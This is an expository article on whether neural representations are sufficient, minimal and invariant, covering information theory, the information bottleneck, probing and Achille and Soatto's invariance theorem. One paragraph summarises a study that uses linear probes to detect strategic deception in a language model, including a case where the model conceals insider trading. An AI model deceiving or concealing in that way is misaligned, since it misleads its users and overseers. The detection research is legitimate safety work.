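# Minimality and sufficiency: testing whether a neural representation discards irrelevant input

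## What sufficiency, minimality and invariance mean

In neuroscience and machine learning, a representation is the activity of a chosen layer of an artificial neural network, or a chosen population of neurons in a brain, in response to an input. A representation is sufficient for a task if it keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the task. It is minimal if it is sufficient and keeps as little information about the input as a sufficient representation can.

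A representation can be sufficient but far from minimal. For example, a recording of a conversation and an accurate transcript are both sufficient for working out which words people spoke, but the recording also contains their accents, the echo of the room and the traffic noise outside. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, pointed out that a transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave, so one can compress the recording a great deal without losing any of the words. The task determines which information is surplus. If the task is to identify the speaker, the accent matters and the transcript is a poor representation.

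Good performance does not show which kind of representation a network has. A network that labels words correctly may have removed information about accent and echo before its last layer, or it may have kept everything until then and picked out the words there. We would call its internal activity invariant only in the first case, because invariant activity carries no information about accent or echo.

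### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy in bits is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the difference:

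I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin flip and is right nine times in ten. The flip has 1 bit of uncertainty before the report and about 0.47 bits after it, so the mutual information between the report and the flip is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Let Y be the task variable, that is, whatever the task asks about (the word spoken, the object in a photograph). Let X be the input and Z the representation. They form a chain,

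Y → X → Z,

which means that Z depends on Y only through X: the network has no access to the right answer except by way of the input. Z may be a fixed function of X or a noisy one. For every such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

No computation on X can add information about Y that X lacks. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the inequality layer by layer. If each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, information about Y can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next, and what one layer loses no later layer can recover. (Some architectures have connections that skip layers, which breaks the chain between single layers, though it still holds between the larger blocks.)

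By this measure, no representation ever beats the raw input. A good representation must therefore do more than keep information, or it would be hard to see what networks are for.

### Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

Sufficiency, the idea of keeping everything relevant, is older than information theory. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) introduced it for estimating an unknown parameter from a sample. A statistic is any quantity computed from the sample. It is sufficient for the parameter if, once the statistic is known, the rest of the sample adds no information about the parameter.

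If a coin of unknown bias lands heads in three of five flips, the heads and tails could have come in ten different orders, all equally likely whatever the bias is. The order therefore doesn't help estimate the bias, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic.

Fisher's definition doesn't limit how much information a sufficient statistic can contain. The full record of the five flips is also sufficient, although *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) remarks that nobody would call a copy of the whole signal an extraction of its relevant part. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a less trivial example. The sample mean is sufficient for estimating the centre of a normal distribution with known spread. So is a pair of means, one over the even-numbered observations and one over the odd-numbered ones. The pair also contains the difference between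 the two means, which has no bearing on the centre.

The remedy, due to Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), is the minimal sufficient statistic, a sufficient statistic that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The pair of half-means is not minimal because one cannot compute it from the overall mean. Equivalently, as Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019) put it in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, any irreversible processing of a minimal sufficient statistic loses information about Y.

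One can also construct a minimal sufficient statistic directly from the posterior, the probability distribution over Y given X = x. As *Trimming the Independent Fat* (2017) describes, this means grouping all inputs that have the same posterior and recording only which group an input falls in. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, notes that the posterior is sufficient for any task and that every other sufficient statistic determines it.

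The label that a classifier outputs is usually not sufficient, because it omits how probable each class is. For example, two photographs may both get the label "cat" when the probability of a cat is 99 percent for one and 55 percent for the other.

Fisher's parameter is a fixed unknown, whereas the task variable of a network varies from input to input and the network itself may be noisy. The definitions for representations use mutual information instead. In the form that Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give them, Z is sufficient for Y when

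I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y),

so that the data processing inequality holds with equality, and Z is minimal when I(Z;X) is the smallest that any sufficient representation attains.

A sufficient statistic Z can be called minimal if it has the smallest I(Z;X) or if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Cvitkovic and Koliander give a theorem that these definitions are equivalent when X and Y are discrete and Z is a deterministic function of X. For continuous X, the equivalence fails in one direction. The mutual information between a continuous input and any continuous, non-constant function of it is infinite, so it can't distinguish functions that discard irrelevant input from those that keep it. Adding noise or rounding makes the values finite, but they then depend on the noise or rounding used.

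When I(Z;X) is finite, a sufficient Z must have I(Z;X) of at least I(X;Y), because a representation cannot share more bits with the task variable than it shares with the input. The excess information, I(Z;X) − I(X;Y), is the number of bits Z carries about the input beyond those that the input shares with the task variable.

### Nuisances and invariance

A nuisance is a variable N that affects the input but is independent of the task variable Y, so that I(N;Y) = 0. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, lighting and camera angle are nuisances if they are independent of which object is shown. If cows always stood in sunshine, lighting would carry information about the label and would not be a nuisance.

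A representation Z is invariant to a nuisance N when I(Z;N) = 0. Achille and Soatto prove that, for a discrete task variable Y, one can always write the input as a function of Y and a single nuisance independent of Y. This nuisance may not be a familiar quantity with a name, like brightness.

A sufficient representation cannot always be strictly invariant to a nuisance. Suppose a camera shows a digit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, but half of the time the contrast is so low that the image is blank. The contrast is independent of the digit, so it is a nuisance. A clear image determines the digit, while a blank one leaves both digits equally likely. A sufficient representation has to preserve that difference, which completely reveals the contrast. The minimal sufficient representation is therefore a copy of the input. It carries 1.5 bits about X, although X shares only 0.5 bits with the digit Y,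 and the 1 bit of excess information cannot be reduced. For such cases Achille and Soatto use a weaker condition, calling a sufficient representation *maximally insensitive* to N when I(Z;N) is as low as sufficiency allows.

### A worked example with three bits

Let Y, N1 and N2 be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the input be X = (Y, N1, N2). The task is to report Y. The input holds 3 bits, of which I(X;Y) = 1 bit is relevant. "Y xor N1" is 1 when Y and N1 differ and 0 when they agree.

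| Representation Z | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;N1,N2) | Sufficient? | Invariant to N1 and N2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| (Y, N1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Y xor N1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

A code can be sufficient without being invariant. Z = X and Z = (Y, N1) both support perfect performance on the task, and both carry nuisance bits. Armstrong works through a similar binary example with any number of nuisance bits and also finds that each nuisance bit the code copies adds one bit to I(Z;X) and nothing to I(Z;Y). Because (Y, N1) is invariant to N2, an experimenter who varied only N2 would not detect its dependence on N1.

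A code can also be invariant without being sufficient. A constant output is the simplest example, since it carries no information about anything. Another is Z = Y xor N1. Flipping N1 while Y stays fixed always changes Z. But because Y is a fair coin, Z alone gives no information about N1, or about Y, although Z and Y together determine N1. I(Z;N) = 0 is a statistical property over many inputs, and it does not mean that the activity would stay the same if the nuisance were changed in a single input.

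I(Z;X) is 1 bit in both of the last two rows, but only Z = Y is minimal, because the other representation is not sufficient. A low I(Z;X) is therefore weak evidence of minimality until one has checked sufficiency. Achille and Soatto's theorem linking minimality to invariance also applies only to sufficient representations.

### The information bottleneck

Outside toy examples the relevant part of an input rarely comes as a separate bit, and Tishby and Zaslavsky warn that for general distributions an exact minimal sufficient statistic may not exist. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek had already replaced the all-or-nothing definition with a trade-off, the information bottleneck. It asks for the representation that minimises

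I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the code keeps about the input, so minimising it favours compression. The second term lowers the objective as the code carries more information about the task variable. The parameter β weights the second term against the first. A change to the code lowers the objective if it adds fewer than β bits about the input for each bit it adds about the task. At β = 0, information about the task has no weight, and the best code maps every input to a single point. As β grows, the best code keeps finer distinctions between inputs.

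Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best code. It assigns input x to codeword z with probability

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. Inputs tend to share a codeword when their posteriors are close, and β controls how close they have to be. Two inputs with identical posteriors get identical treatment at every β, which is the lumping recipe for minimal sufficient statistics again.

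In the three-bit example, the objective is 3 − β for Z = X, 2 − β for (Y, N1), 1 − β for Y, 1 for Y xor N1 and 0 for a constant. Z = Y minimizes it for every β above 1, and the constant does for every β below 1. Armstrong shows that the same jump at β = 1 occurs whenever the input completely determines the task variable, so in that common case β mainly selects between two solutions rather than gradually adjusting how much information Z keeps.

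Papers put the trade-off parameter on different terms, so readers comparing them need to check which one it multiplies. Tishby and Zaslavsky, like Armstrong, follow the original and multiply the relevance term by β. Achille and Soatto minimise H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X), with β on the compression term, as do Cvitkovic and Koliander. The two objectives have the same solutions if β is replaced by 1/β, but a large β means "keep more" in the first convention and "discard more" in the second. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) uses γ, and the constraint on the code vanishes as γ goes to zero.

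### Probes

These quantities are all easy to compute for three coin flips. For a real network, with thousands of units and inputs from an unknown distribution, researchers more often use a probe, which is a separate model trained to predict some quantity from the network's activity while the network's own weights stay frozen. If the probe predicts Y well from a hidden layer, that layer carries information about Y. Researchers can also train a probe to predict a nuisance or the whole input.

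A probe that predicts Y from a code shows that the code contains information about Y, but a probe that fails may just be the wrong kind of model. For example, the codes (Y, N1) and (Y xor N1, N1) determine each other, so every mutual information in the table's second row is the same for both. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, can predict Y perfectly from the first code but not from the second.

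A successful probe does not by itself show that a network filters its input. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that the input is trivially sufficient for the posterior, so a flexible enough probe will recover the posterior from a hidden layer that only copies the input. A researcher may then wrongly credit the layer with a computation that the probe performed. They call this the readout fallacy and propose requiring minimality as well as sufficiency. In the table, a probe for Y succeeds equally well on X, (Y, N1) and Y, although X keeps both nuisance bits, (Y, N1) keeps one and Y keeps neither.

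## The view that decoding and reuse are evidence enough

Many researchers who look for a quantity inside a network test whether a decoder, or probe, can read it from a layer. Some also test whether a second network can use the layer, with the layer's weights fixed, for a task the layer wasn't trained for. If both tests succeed, they say that the layer represents the quantity, without asking what else the network keeps.

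There is a good argument that decoding and reuse are evidence enough. Later neurons can use only the activity that reaches them. If that activity contains what they need in a form they can use, surplus information does not harm performance on the task, and a definition of "represents" that excludes such a layer looks arbitrary. Reuse also answers the worry that a decoder may have found something no network would ever use, because in a reuse test a network does use it.

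The most thorough work of this kind concerns uncertainty. People who judge an object by sight and touch together give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at that moment, and they do so almost optimally. To do this, they need a best guess from each sense and also a sense of how far to trust it, which amounts to the width of the posterior. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, asked whether ordinary networks learn how far to trust each guess when training corrects only their answers.

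### Networks trained only on their errors

Researchers had wired earlier networks of this kind by hand or trained them with the full posterior as the target. Orhan and Ma trained theirs with only the true stimulus value or the correct label as the target on each trial. They used nine tasks from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Seven were the main tasks, and two tested reuse.

The input is a set of spike counts from simulated neurons. In most of the tasks each neuron has a preferred stimulus value, near which it fires most, and its count varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution. A gain, which changes from trial to trial, multiplies the average firing of a whole population. Contrast probably has this effect on neurons in visual cortex that respond to orientation. Higher gain means more spikes and a more reliable signal. The counts feed 200 hidden units, each of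 which takes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative, and an output unit then reads the hidden layer. (The one task that needs memory uses a recurrent network.)

In cue combination, two populations respond to the same stimulus S. Let x₁ and x₂ be their spike counts and φ the list of preferred values. If all stimuli are equally likely, the best estimate is approximately

ŝ = φᵀ(x₁ + x₂) / 1ᵀ(x₁ + x₂).

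The numerator adds up one preferred value per spike and the denominator counts the spikes, so ŝ is the average preferred value over all spikes. The more reliable cue contributes more spikes and therefore gets more weight. The variance of the posterior is the squared width of the tuning curves divided by the total spike count. A hundred spike counts thus reduce to two numbers, the average preferred value and the total count. Although the gain is a nuisance variable, a sufficient representation cannot discard it altogether, because low gain means few spikes and a wide posterior.

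| Task | What the network reports | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | one stimulus, from two noisy cues | 0.25 |
| Coordinate transformation | an object's position relative to the head, from its position relative to the eye and the eye's own position | 0.56 |
| Kalman filtering | the current value of a drifting signal | 0.21 |
| Causal inference | whether two measurements have the same source | 0.18 |
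| Stimulus demixing | which of four odours a mixture contains | 0.35 |
| Binary categorisation | which of two overlapping categories an orientation belongs to | −0.03 |
| Visual search | whether a target is among four items | −0.13 |

For continuous quantities, the score is the fractional error, 100 × (E − E_opt)/E_opt, where E is the network's root mean squared error and E_opt is that of the posterior mean, the best possible estimate. For categories, the score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's output, expressed as a percentage of the mutual information between label and input. On this categorical score, a network that reproduces the posterior gets 0 percent, and one that outputs the prior gets 100 percent.

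The trained networks came close to the optimum on all seven tasks. Simpler models that ignored differences in reliability did much worse, except in coordinate transformation, where the best answer does not depend on reliability. Orhan and Ma also looked for the smallest hidden layer that would bring a network within 10 percent of the optimum (15 percent for visual search). In every task, the size of this layer grew more slowly than the number of input neurons. The table gives the growth exponents from *The Inevitability of Probability* (Orhan and Ma, 2016), the preprint of the same work. With an exponent of 0.56, a network with ten times as many input neurons needs about 3.6 times as many hidden units. For the last two tasks, the growth is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

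The networks also generalized to combinations of reliability that were absent from training. In one cue-combination experiment, the training set was 50 examples in which both gains were 5 or both were 25. The test covered all 25 pairs of gains from 5 to 25 in steps of 5, and the error was 10.9 percent above the optimum. Orhan and Ma then showed the two populations different stimuli to measure how much weight the network gave each cue. The weights shifted correctly as the ratio of the gains went from one fifth to five. This is impressive because the two gains had always been equal in training, which gave the network little reason to weight one cue more than the other.

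Orhan and Ma acknowledge that part of the success comes from the task itself. Doubling all the spike counts leaves ŝ unchanged, so the right answer a network has learned at one overall level is also right at others. The rest depends on how networks of this type happen to behave outside their training data. The test gains also all lay within the range of the training gains. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), a conference abstract, points out that this is interpolation and reports that networks trained only on low gains did not generalise reliably to higher ones.

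### Adding a third cue

Accurate estimates do not show that the hidden layer represents uncertainty. The posterior mean minimizes squared error, so a network could weight its two cues correctly and then discard the width of the posterior. Kalman filtering requires the network to keep that width, because a good estimate at one moment depends on how uncertain the previous one was. Orhan and Ma needed a separate test for cue combination and coordinate transformation.

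They trained a network on two cues, froze its hidden layer, and connected that layer to a larger network that also received input from a third population of neurons. They then trained the rest of the larger network to estimate S from all three cues. It could get information about the first two cues only through the frozen layer.

Suppose the first two cues together produce 30 spikes with an average preferred value of 10, and the third produces 10 spikes with an average of 16. The best estimate is (30 × 10 + 10 × 16)/40 = 11.5. If the frozen layer passed on only the value 10, without the spike count, the larger network would not have enough information to determine how far to move the estimate from 10 toward 16.

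The combined networks came close to the optimum, so the frozen layer had kept most of the information about the posterior's width. The test also worked with a layer trained on coordinate transformation, even though that task does not require tracking reliability, and when the training penalised absolute error instead of squared error.

Orhan and Ma also identified how the networks represented uncertainty. In the coordinate transformation network, stronger input left the average hidden activity almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.09) but concentrated it in fewer units (a correlation of 0.81 with a measure of sparsity). The weights from input to hidden units were negative on average and the hidden units' baseline drive was positive, so stronger input silenced more units, while those that stayed active responded more strongly. When the output divided by the total hidden activity, the average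 activity level represented the uncertainty instead, which shows that the task alone does not determine the format.

### Monkeys and language models

Neuroscientists reason much the same way about brains. Walker, Cotton, Ma and Tolias (2020), in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys while the animals sorted oriented patterns into two overlapping categories. From the activity on each trial they decoded a likelihood function, which gives the probability of that activity for each possible orientation. A wide function means high uncertainty. The decoded functions predicted the monkeys' choices better than a best estimate of the orientation did, even among trials with the same stimulus. The rest of the monkey's brain plays the role of the larger network in the three-cue test, since it appears to use the uncertainty that the experimenters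 decoded.

Orhan and Ma had already compared their networks with animals on a categorisation task of this design. A network given the same sequence of trials as one monkey matched that monkey's learning curve. Six human subjects consistently did better than the networks, possibly because the experimenters had shown them examples of each category beforehand.

Probing studies of language models often rely on the same inference. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes linear probes trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. The training examples were simple, but the tests included more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. The probes still separated the two kinds of response well, scoring between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale where 0.5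 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the team did not consider them reliable enough to serve as a safeguard. These scores do not by themselves show that the model represents its own deception, because a good reader could often detect the deception from the text of the conversation alone, which the model received as input.

### A copying layer passes the same tests

Kalburge and Lengyel argue that the readout fallacy, crediting a layer with a computation that its decoder performed, can occur in the three-cue test too. The frozen layer could be replaced with a network that only copies its input. Each of the 100 input neurons would connect to its own hidden unit with a weight of 1, and the other 100 hidden units would be unused. Spike counts are never negative, so the hidden units would pass them on unchanged. The larger network would then receive the raw counts for all three cues and could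 learn to combine them just as well as it did with the frozen layer.

The copying layer passes both the decoding test and the reuse test, although it has not computed or discarded anything. The photoreceptors of the eye would also pass the decoding test, because one could decode task-relevant posteriors from them, as Kalburge and Lengyel observe about early sensory areas in general.

Orhan and Ma nearly make this point when they discuss why the uncertainty survives. They expect finer features of the posterior to be generally decodable from hidden layers, because even a small number of random weighted sums of an input can preserve the information in it. If that is the reason, the three-cue result mainly shows that a wide layer rarely loses much information, and the network need not have learned anything about probability from training.

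The monkey experiment is stronger evidence because the link with the animals' choices suggests that the information affects behaviour. But random variation in the retina that made an orientation harder to judge would also affect behaviour, so the link does not show that visual cortex performs the inference or filters anything out. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* criticises both studies for testing whether one can decode the posterior but not whether the code drops irrelevant input.

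A defender could accept that the copying layer represents the posterior, since later neurons can obtain it from there. This position is consistent, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know what information is available to later neurons. But Orhan and Ma claim that probabilistic inference emerges in networks through training, and a test that accepts the copying layer can't support that claim, because it doesn't distinguish a layer that has done some inference from one that has done none.

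### Restricting the decoder

Researchers usually draw that distinction by limiting what the decoder can do. If it can only take weighted sums, any harder computation has to happen in the layer. As a control, Orhan and Ma gave some networks random hidden weights and trained only the output, which reads the hidden layer linearly. In cue combination, the error of these networks was more than twice the optimum, while fully trained networks of the same size came close to it. Random layers presumably preserve much of the input too, so much of the difference must come from how easily a linear decoder can read the answer from the layer.

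Whether the restriction catches a copying layer depends on the task. In cue combination it does not, if the decoder's job is to produce the posterior. For independent Poisson neurons whose tuning curves fᵢ cover the stimulus range evenly,

log p(S|x) = Σᵢ xᵢ log fᵢ(S) + log p(S) + constant,

where the constant does not depend on S. Each spike from neuron i adds the same curve, log fᵢ(S), and the gain drops out. The logarithm of the posterior is therefore a weighted sum of the raw spike counts, which a linear decoder can read straight from a copy of the input.

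Coordinate transformation is harder because the posterior for a sum of two stimuli has to account for every pair of values with that sum, and no weighted sum of spike counts does this. On this task, Kalburge and Lengyel found that a linear decoder did worse on the copying layer than on a layer built to encode the posterior. Its performance on trained networks fell between the two.

The verdict on the same layer can even change within one task, depending on the form of answer the experimenter asks for. In cue combination, the copying layer passes if a linear decoder has to output the logarithm of the posterior, but fails if it has to output the estimate ŝ, because the formula for ŝ divides by the total spike count, which a linear decoder cannot do. A strict limit on the decoder can also reject a layer that holds the answer, as in the three-bit example, where a linear probe could not read Y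 from the exclusive-or code. The restriction is useful for testing whether a particular kind of later neuron could use a layer, but it is a poor general test of whether the layer did any inference.

### Comparing with the raw input

Another reply is to run the same decoder on the raw input and credit the layer only with the improvement over that baseline. For the deception probes, this would mean training a comparable classifier on the text alone. This is a sensible control because it removes the most obvious cases of the readout fallacy, since a layer that only copies its input shows no improvement.

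With an unlimited decoder, however, no layer can improve on the raw input, because of the data processing inequality. The comparison therefore needs a limited decoder, which raises the problem of choosing one. In cue combination, suppose a layer computed the posterior perfectly and kept nothing else. A linear decoder whose target was the log posterior would do no better on that layer than on the raw input. The control would miss a real computation because its result is also easy to decode from the input.

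The results from small networks support this view better. Orhan and Ma report that performance levelled off at very small sizes, usually tens of hidden units. That is too few to copy a hundred inputs unit by unit, so a network that performs well at that size must have combined its inputs. But the main simulations used 200 hidden units, enough for two complete copies of the input from two populations of 50 neurons.

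A layer with 200 units can also compute the answer and keep the input. For example, 100 units could copy the spike counts while the other 100 do what a trained network of that size would do. A linear decoder would read ŝ far better from this layer than from the raw input, so the layer would pass the comparison, and a network with a third cue could easily use it. But the layer would be no more invariant than the copying network, because a decoder could still recover the original spike counts from the first 100 units.

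## The view that only a minimal sufficient code shows invariance

A layer can compute the answer and also keep a copy of its input, so a test for invariance has to check what the layer encodes besides the answer. Kalburge and Lengyel propose testing whether a sufficient code is also minimal, meaning that it carries as little information about the input as a sufficient code can. Such a code should not encode irrelevant variables, including ones nobody thought to test. The more obvious test is to pick some nuisances, such as contrast or camera angle, and check that no decoder can read them from the layer. Kalburge and Lengyel object that such tests can never cover every possible nuisance.

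The argument relies on Achille and Soatto's theorem that, among sufficient representations, the minimal ones are exactly those that are maximally insensitive to nuisances. They argue that compression and invariance are different things, so the theorem is not true by definition, though it can sound that way. They also say they knew of no earlier proof except for special tasks like clustering and for small perturbations.

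### Splitting the input into task and nuisance

The proof uses the lemma mentioned earlier, that for a discrete task variable Y one can always write the input as a function of Y and a single nuisance N:

X = f(Y, N).

Most features of an input depend on the task variable to some extent, so they are not nuisances. Suppose the input is an animal's weight and the task is to name its species. Weight is not a nuisance, because horses weigh more than cats. But the animal's weight percentile within its own species, N, is independent of the species, because percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both cats and horses. The species and N together determine the weight.

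Achille and Soatto use this construction for the general case, with f as the inverse of the cumulative distribution of X for each value of Y. An image consists of many numbers, so they first encode them all as a single real number, which is always possible in principle.

Information theorists call this result the functional representation lemma. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, state it for any pair of random variables, so Y need not be discrete.

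### The bound on nuisance information

Now let N be any nuisance and Z any sufficient representation that depends on Y and N only through X. Achille and Soatto prove that

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the excess information. The proof has four steps.

1. I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X). All the information Z has about Y and N comes by way of X, so the data processing inequality applies to the pair (Y, N).
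2. I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). This is the chain rule: the information about a pair is the information about one member, plus the information about the other for someone who already knows the first.
3. I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y). The left side equals H(Y|N) − H(Y|Z,N). Because N is independent of Y, H(Y|N) is just H(Y). Learning N in addition to Z cannot raise the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|Z,N) ≤ H(Y|Z). The difference is therefore at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which is I(Z;Y).
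4. I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), because Z is sufficient.

Steps 1 and 2 give I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|N), and steps 3 and 4 replace the last term with I(X;Y), which is no larger. In effect, a sufficient code carries I(Z;X) bits about the input, of which I(X;Y) are needed for the task and only the rest can be about a nuisance.

N can also be a list of variables, as long as the list as a whole is independent of Y. The bound then limits how much information the code contains about all of them together.

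The bound requires the representation to be sufficient. Achille and Soatto (2017) state it for any representation in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, but Z = N1 violates it in the example with three independent bits. That code carries 1 bit about the input and I(X;Y) is also 1 bit, so the bound would be zero, yet the code reveals N1 completely.

### A nuisance that accounts for the excess

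The bound shows that a code with no excess information is invariant to every nuisance. The converse requires that a code with excess information carry information about at least one nuisance, and the lemma provides a candidate for that nuisance.

Take the N for which X = f(Y, N). The pair (Y, N) now contains everything that X contains, so step 1 becomes an equality, and

I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε, where ε = I(Z;Y|N) − I(X;Y).

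Steps 3 and 4 show that the residual ε is never negative. It is also at most H(Y) − I(X;Y), which equals H(Y|X), because no code can contain more than H(Y) bits about Y.

H(Y|X) is the label noise, the uncertainty about the right answer that remains once the whole input is known. If every input has exactly one right answer, H(Y|X) and ε are both zero, and all the excess information is about N.

In this noiseless case, a sufficient code is therefore minimal if and only if it is invariant to every nuisance. The label Y is a sufficient code with no excess, so a minimal sufficient code has no excess either, and the bound implies that it is invariant to every nuisance. Conversely, a sufficient code that is invariant to every nuisance is invariant to the N of the lemma, so it has no excess and is minimal.

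Achille and Soatto argue that label noise is usually zero, or at least far smaller than I(Z;X), and that one can generally ignore the residual. *Representation Learning and Information Bottleneck* (2019), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, omits the residual.

### Bottlenecks and stacked layers

The slides describe minimality as easy to enforce and invariance as difficult. Training a network directly for invariance to lighting would require knowing the lighting in each photograph or producing the same photograph under many lights, while reducing I(Z;X) requires neither.

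The first of Achille and Soatto's three corollaries concerns training. If one minimises H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) and lets β shrink toward zero, the solution is sufficient and as insensitive to nuisances as sufficiency allows. The first term corresponds to the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers, so this amounts to ordinary training with a small penalty on the information the representation keeps about the input.

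The second corollary is about architecture. Suppose one layer feeds the next, X → Z₁ → Z₂. The second layer cannot know more about X than passes between the layers, so I(Z₂;X) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂). If Z₂ is still sufficient, the bound becomes

I(Z₂;N) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(X;Y).

Anything that restricts the flow of information between the layers lowers this ceiling. A smaller second layer can do this, as can dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. But the ceiling depends on the number of bits, and the number of units is a poor measure of that. In their paper on control, Achille and Soatto describe representations that have far more dimensions than the data but contain less information.

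The ceiling can drop even when the code keeps all its information about a particular nuisance. In the three-bit example, let Z₁ be a copy of X and let Z₂ be (Y, N1). The ceiling drops from 2 bits to 1 between the first layer and the second, but Z₂ still contains all of N1.

The third corollary is that stacking layers increases insensitivity. In a chain of layers, no layer can have more information about a nuisance than the layer before it. If the last layer is sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to the nuisance as every earlier layer. It may be no more insensitive, because layers that only copy their input discard nothing. Achille and Soatto also warn against simply adding layers, since the corollary assumes that training has made the last layer sufficient, which gets harder as networks grow.

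### Nuisances that nobody listed

The practical appeal of the theorem is that a minimality test can detect a nuisance without anyone having named it. Consider a network that has to tell which of two people appears in a photograph. The lamp is on the left or the right (N1), the head is turned to the left or the right (N2), and all the combinations are equally likely. "N1 xor N2" is 1 when the lamp and the head are on different sides, which puts the face in shadow. Suppose the network's code is

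Z = (Y, N1 xor N2),

so that it keeps the person's identity and whether the face is in shadow.

No decoder can recover the position of the lamp from Z better than chance, because a face in shadow is equally compatible with a lamp on either side. The same is true of the direction of the head. I(Z;N1) and I(Z;N2) are both exactly zero, so the code passes both tests for invariance. But it carries 2 bits about the input, when 1 bit is enough for the task. By the theorem, the extra bit must be information about some nuisance.

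The researcher could have detected this code's dependence on the nuisances in other ways. A decoder for the pair (N1, N2) would rule out two of the four combinations, and moving the lamp while holding everything else fixed would change Z. But both methods require knowing which variables to include. With twenty binary nuisances, a code might keep any of more than a million such exclusive-or combinations, and a joint decoder covers them all only if it includes all twenty variables.

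Testing a network on unfamiliar conditions is similarly incomplete, because it covers only the conditions the experimenter chose. Kalburge and Lengyel add that such a test cannot detect redundant information within the range of the training data. A network might generalise well to new levels of contrast and still keep a copy of every input.

This definition of a nuisance is also broader than in much of the earlier mathematical work on invariance, which assumed that nuisances act like rotations or shifts and so can be reversed. Achille and Soatto (2016) point out in *Information Dropout* that this approach does not work for occlusion, because information is lost when one object hides another. Their theorem covers occlusion without special treatment because it only requires N to be a random variable independent of Y.

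Because the test is this general, it measures the amount of surplus information but does not identify its content. In the example, the researcher would learn that the code holds one bit too many, but not that the bit is about shadow. To find that out, the researcher would still need a decoder and a guess about what to decode.

### When the labels are noisy

With noisy labels, excess information no longer reliably shows that the code could have discarded something. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y equal X except that it is flipped with probability 0.1. The label noise H(Y|X) is about 0.47 bits, so I(X;Y) is about 0.53 bits. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.1 when X = 0. A sufficient code must distinguish these two cases, which takes the full bit. Its excess is therefore about 0.47 bits, even though the input contains nothing irrelevant to discard.

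Let N be 1 when the label is flipped and 0 otherwise. N is independent of Y, and Y and N together determine X, so N is a nuisance of the kind the lemma requires. But N is also independent of X, so the code Z = X carries no information about N, and the whole 0.47-bit excess is the residual ε.

Other choices of N divide the excess differently. In the percentile construction, N is a number between 0 and 1, and X is 0 if N is below 0.9 (when Y = 0) or below 0.1 (when Y = 1). N alone determines X when it is under 0.1 or over 0.9, so the code has 0.2 bits of information about N. The residual is about 0.27 bits, the smallest possible value here according to a formula by Li and El Gamal. No sufficient code can have less excess with either choice of N.

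Li and El Gamal also prove that, for any task, some choice of N keeps the residual to at most log₂(I(X;Y) + 1) + 4 bits. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (2026) tightens this bound to roughly log₂ I(X;Y) + 0.08 bits in the worst case when I(X;Y) is large. The residual can therefore be a small share of the total when a task has many bits of relevant information, but when it has only one or two, the residual can easily be as large as the effect being measured.

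Adding noise to the code does not help. If Z is X flipped with probability 0.1, I(Z;X) falls to 0.53 bits, the apparent target, but I(Z;Y) falls to 0.32 bits, so the code is no longer sufficient. In *Information Dropout*, Achille and Soatto consider a similar noisy bit and note that the only deterministic codes are a copy and a constant. For some values of β, a noisy code achieves a better trade-off than either, but this is useful only if losing some information about the task is acceptable.

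The right floor for I(Z;X) is the entropy of the posterior. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that a sufficient code must carry at least as many bits about the input as the posterior p(Y|X) does, because the posterior is a function of every such code:

I(Z;X) ≥ H(p(Y|X)).

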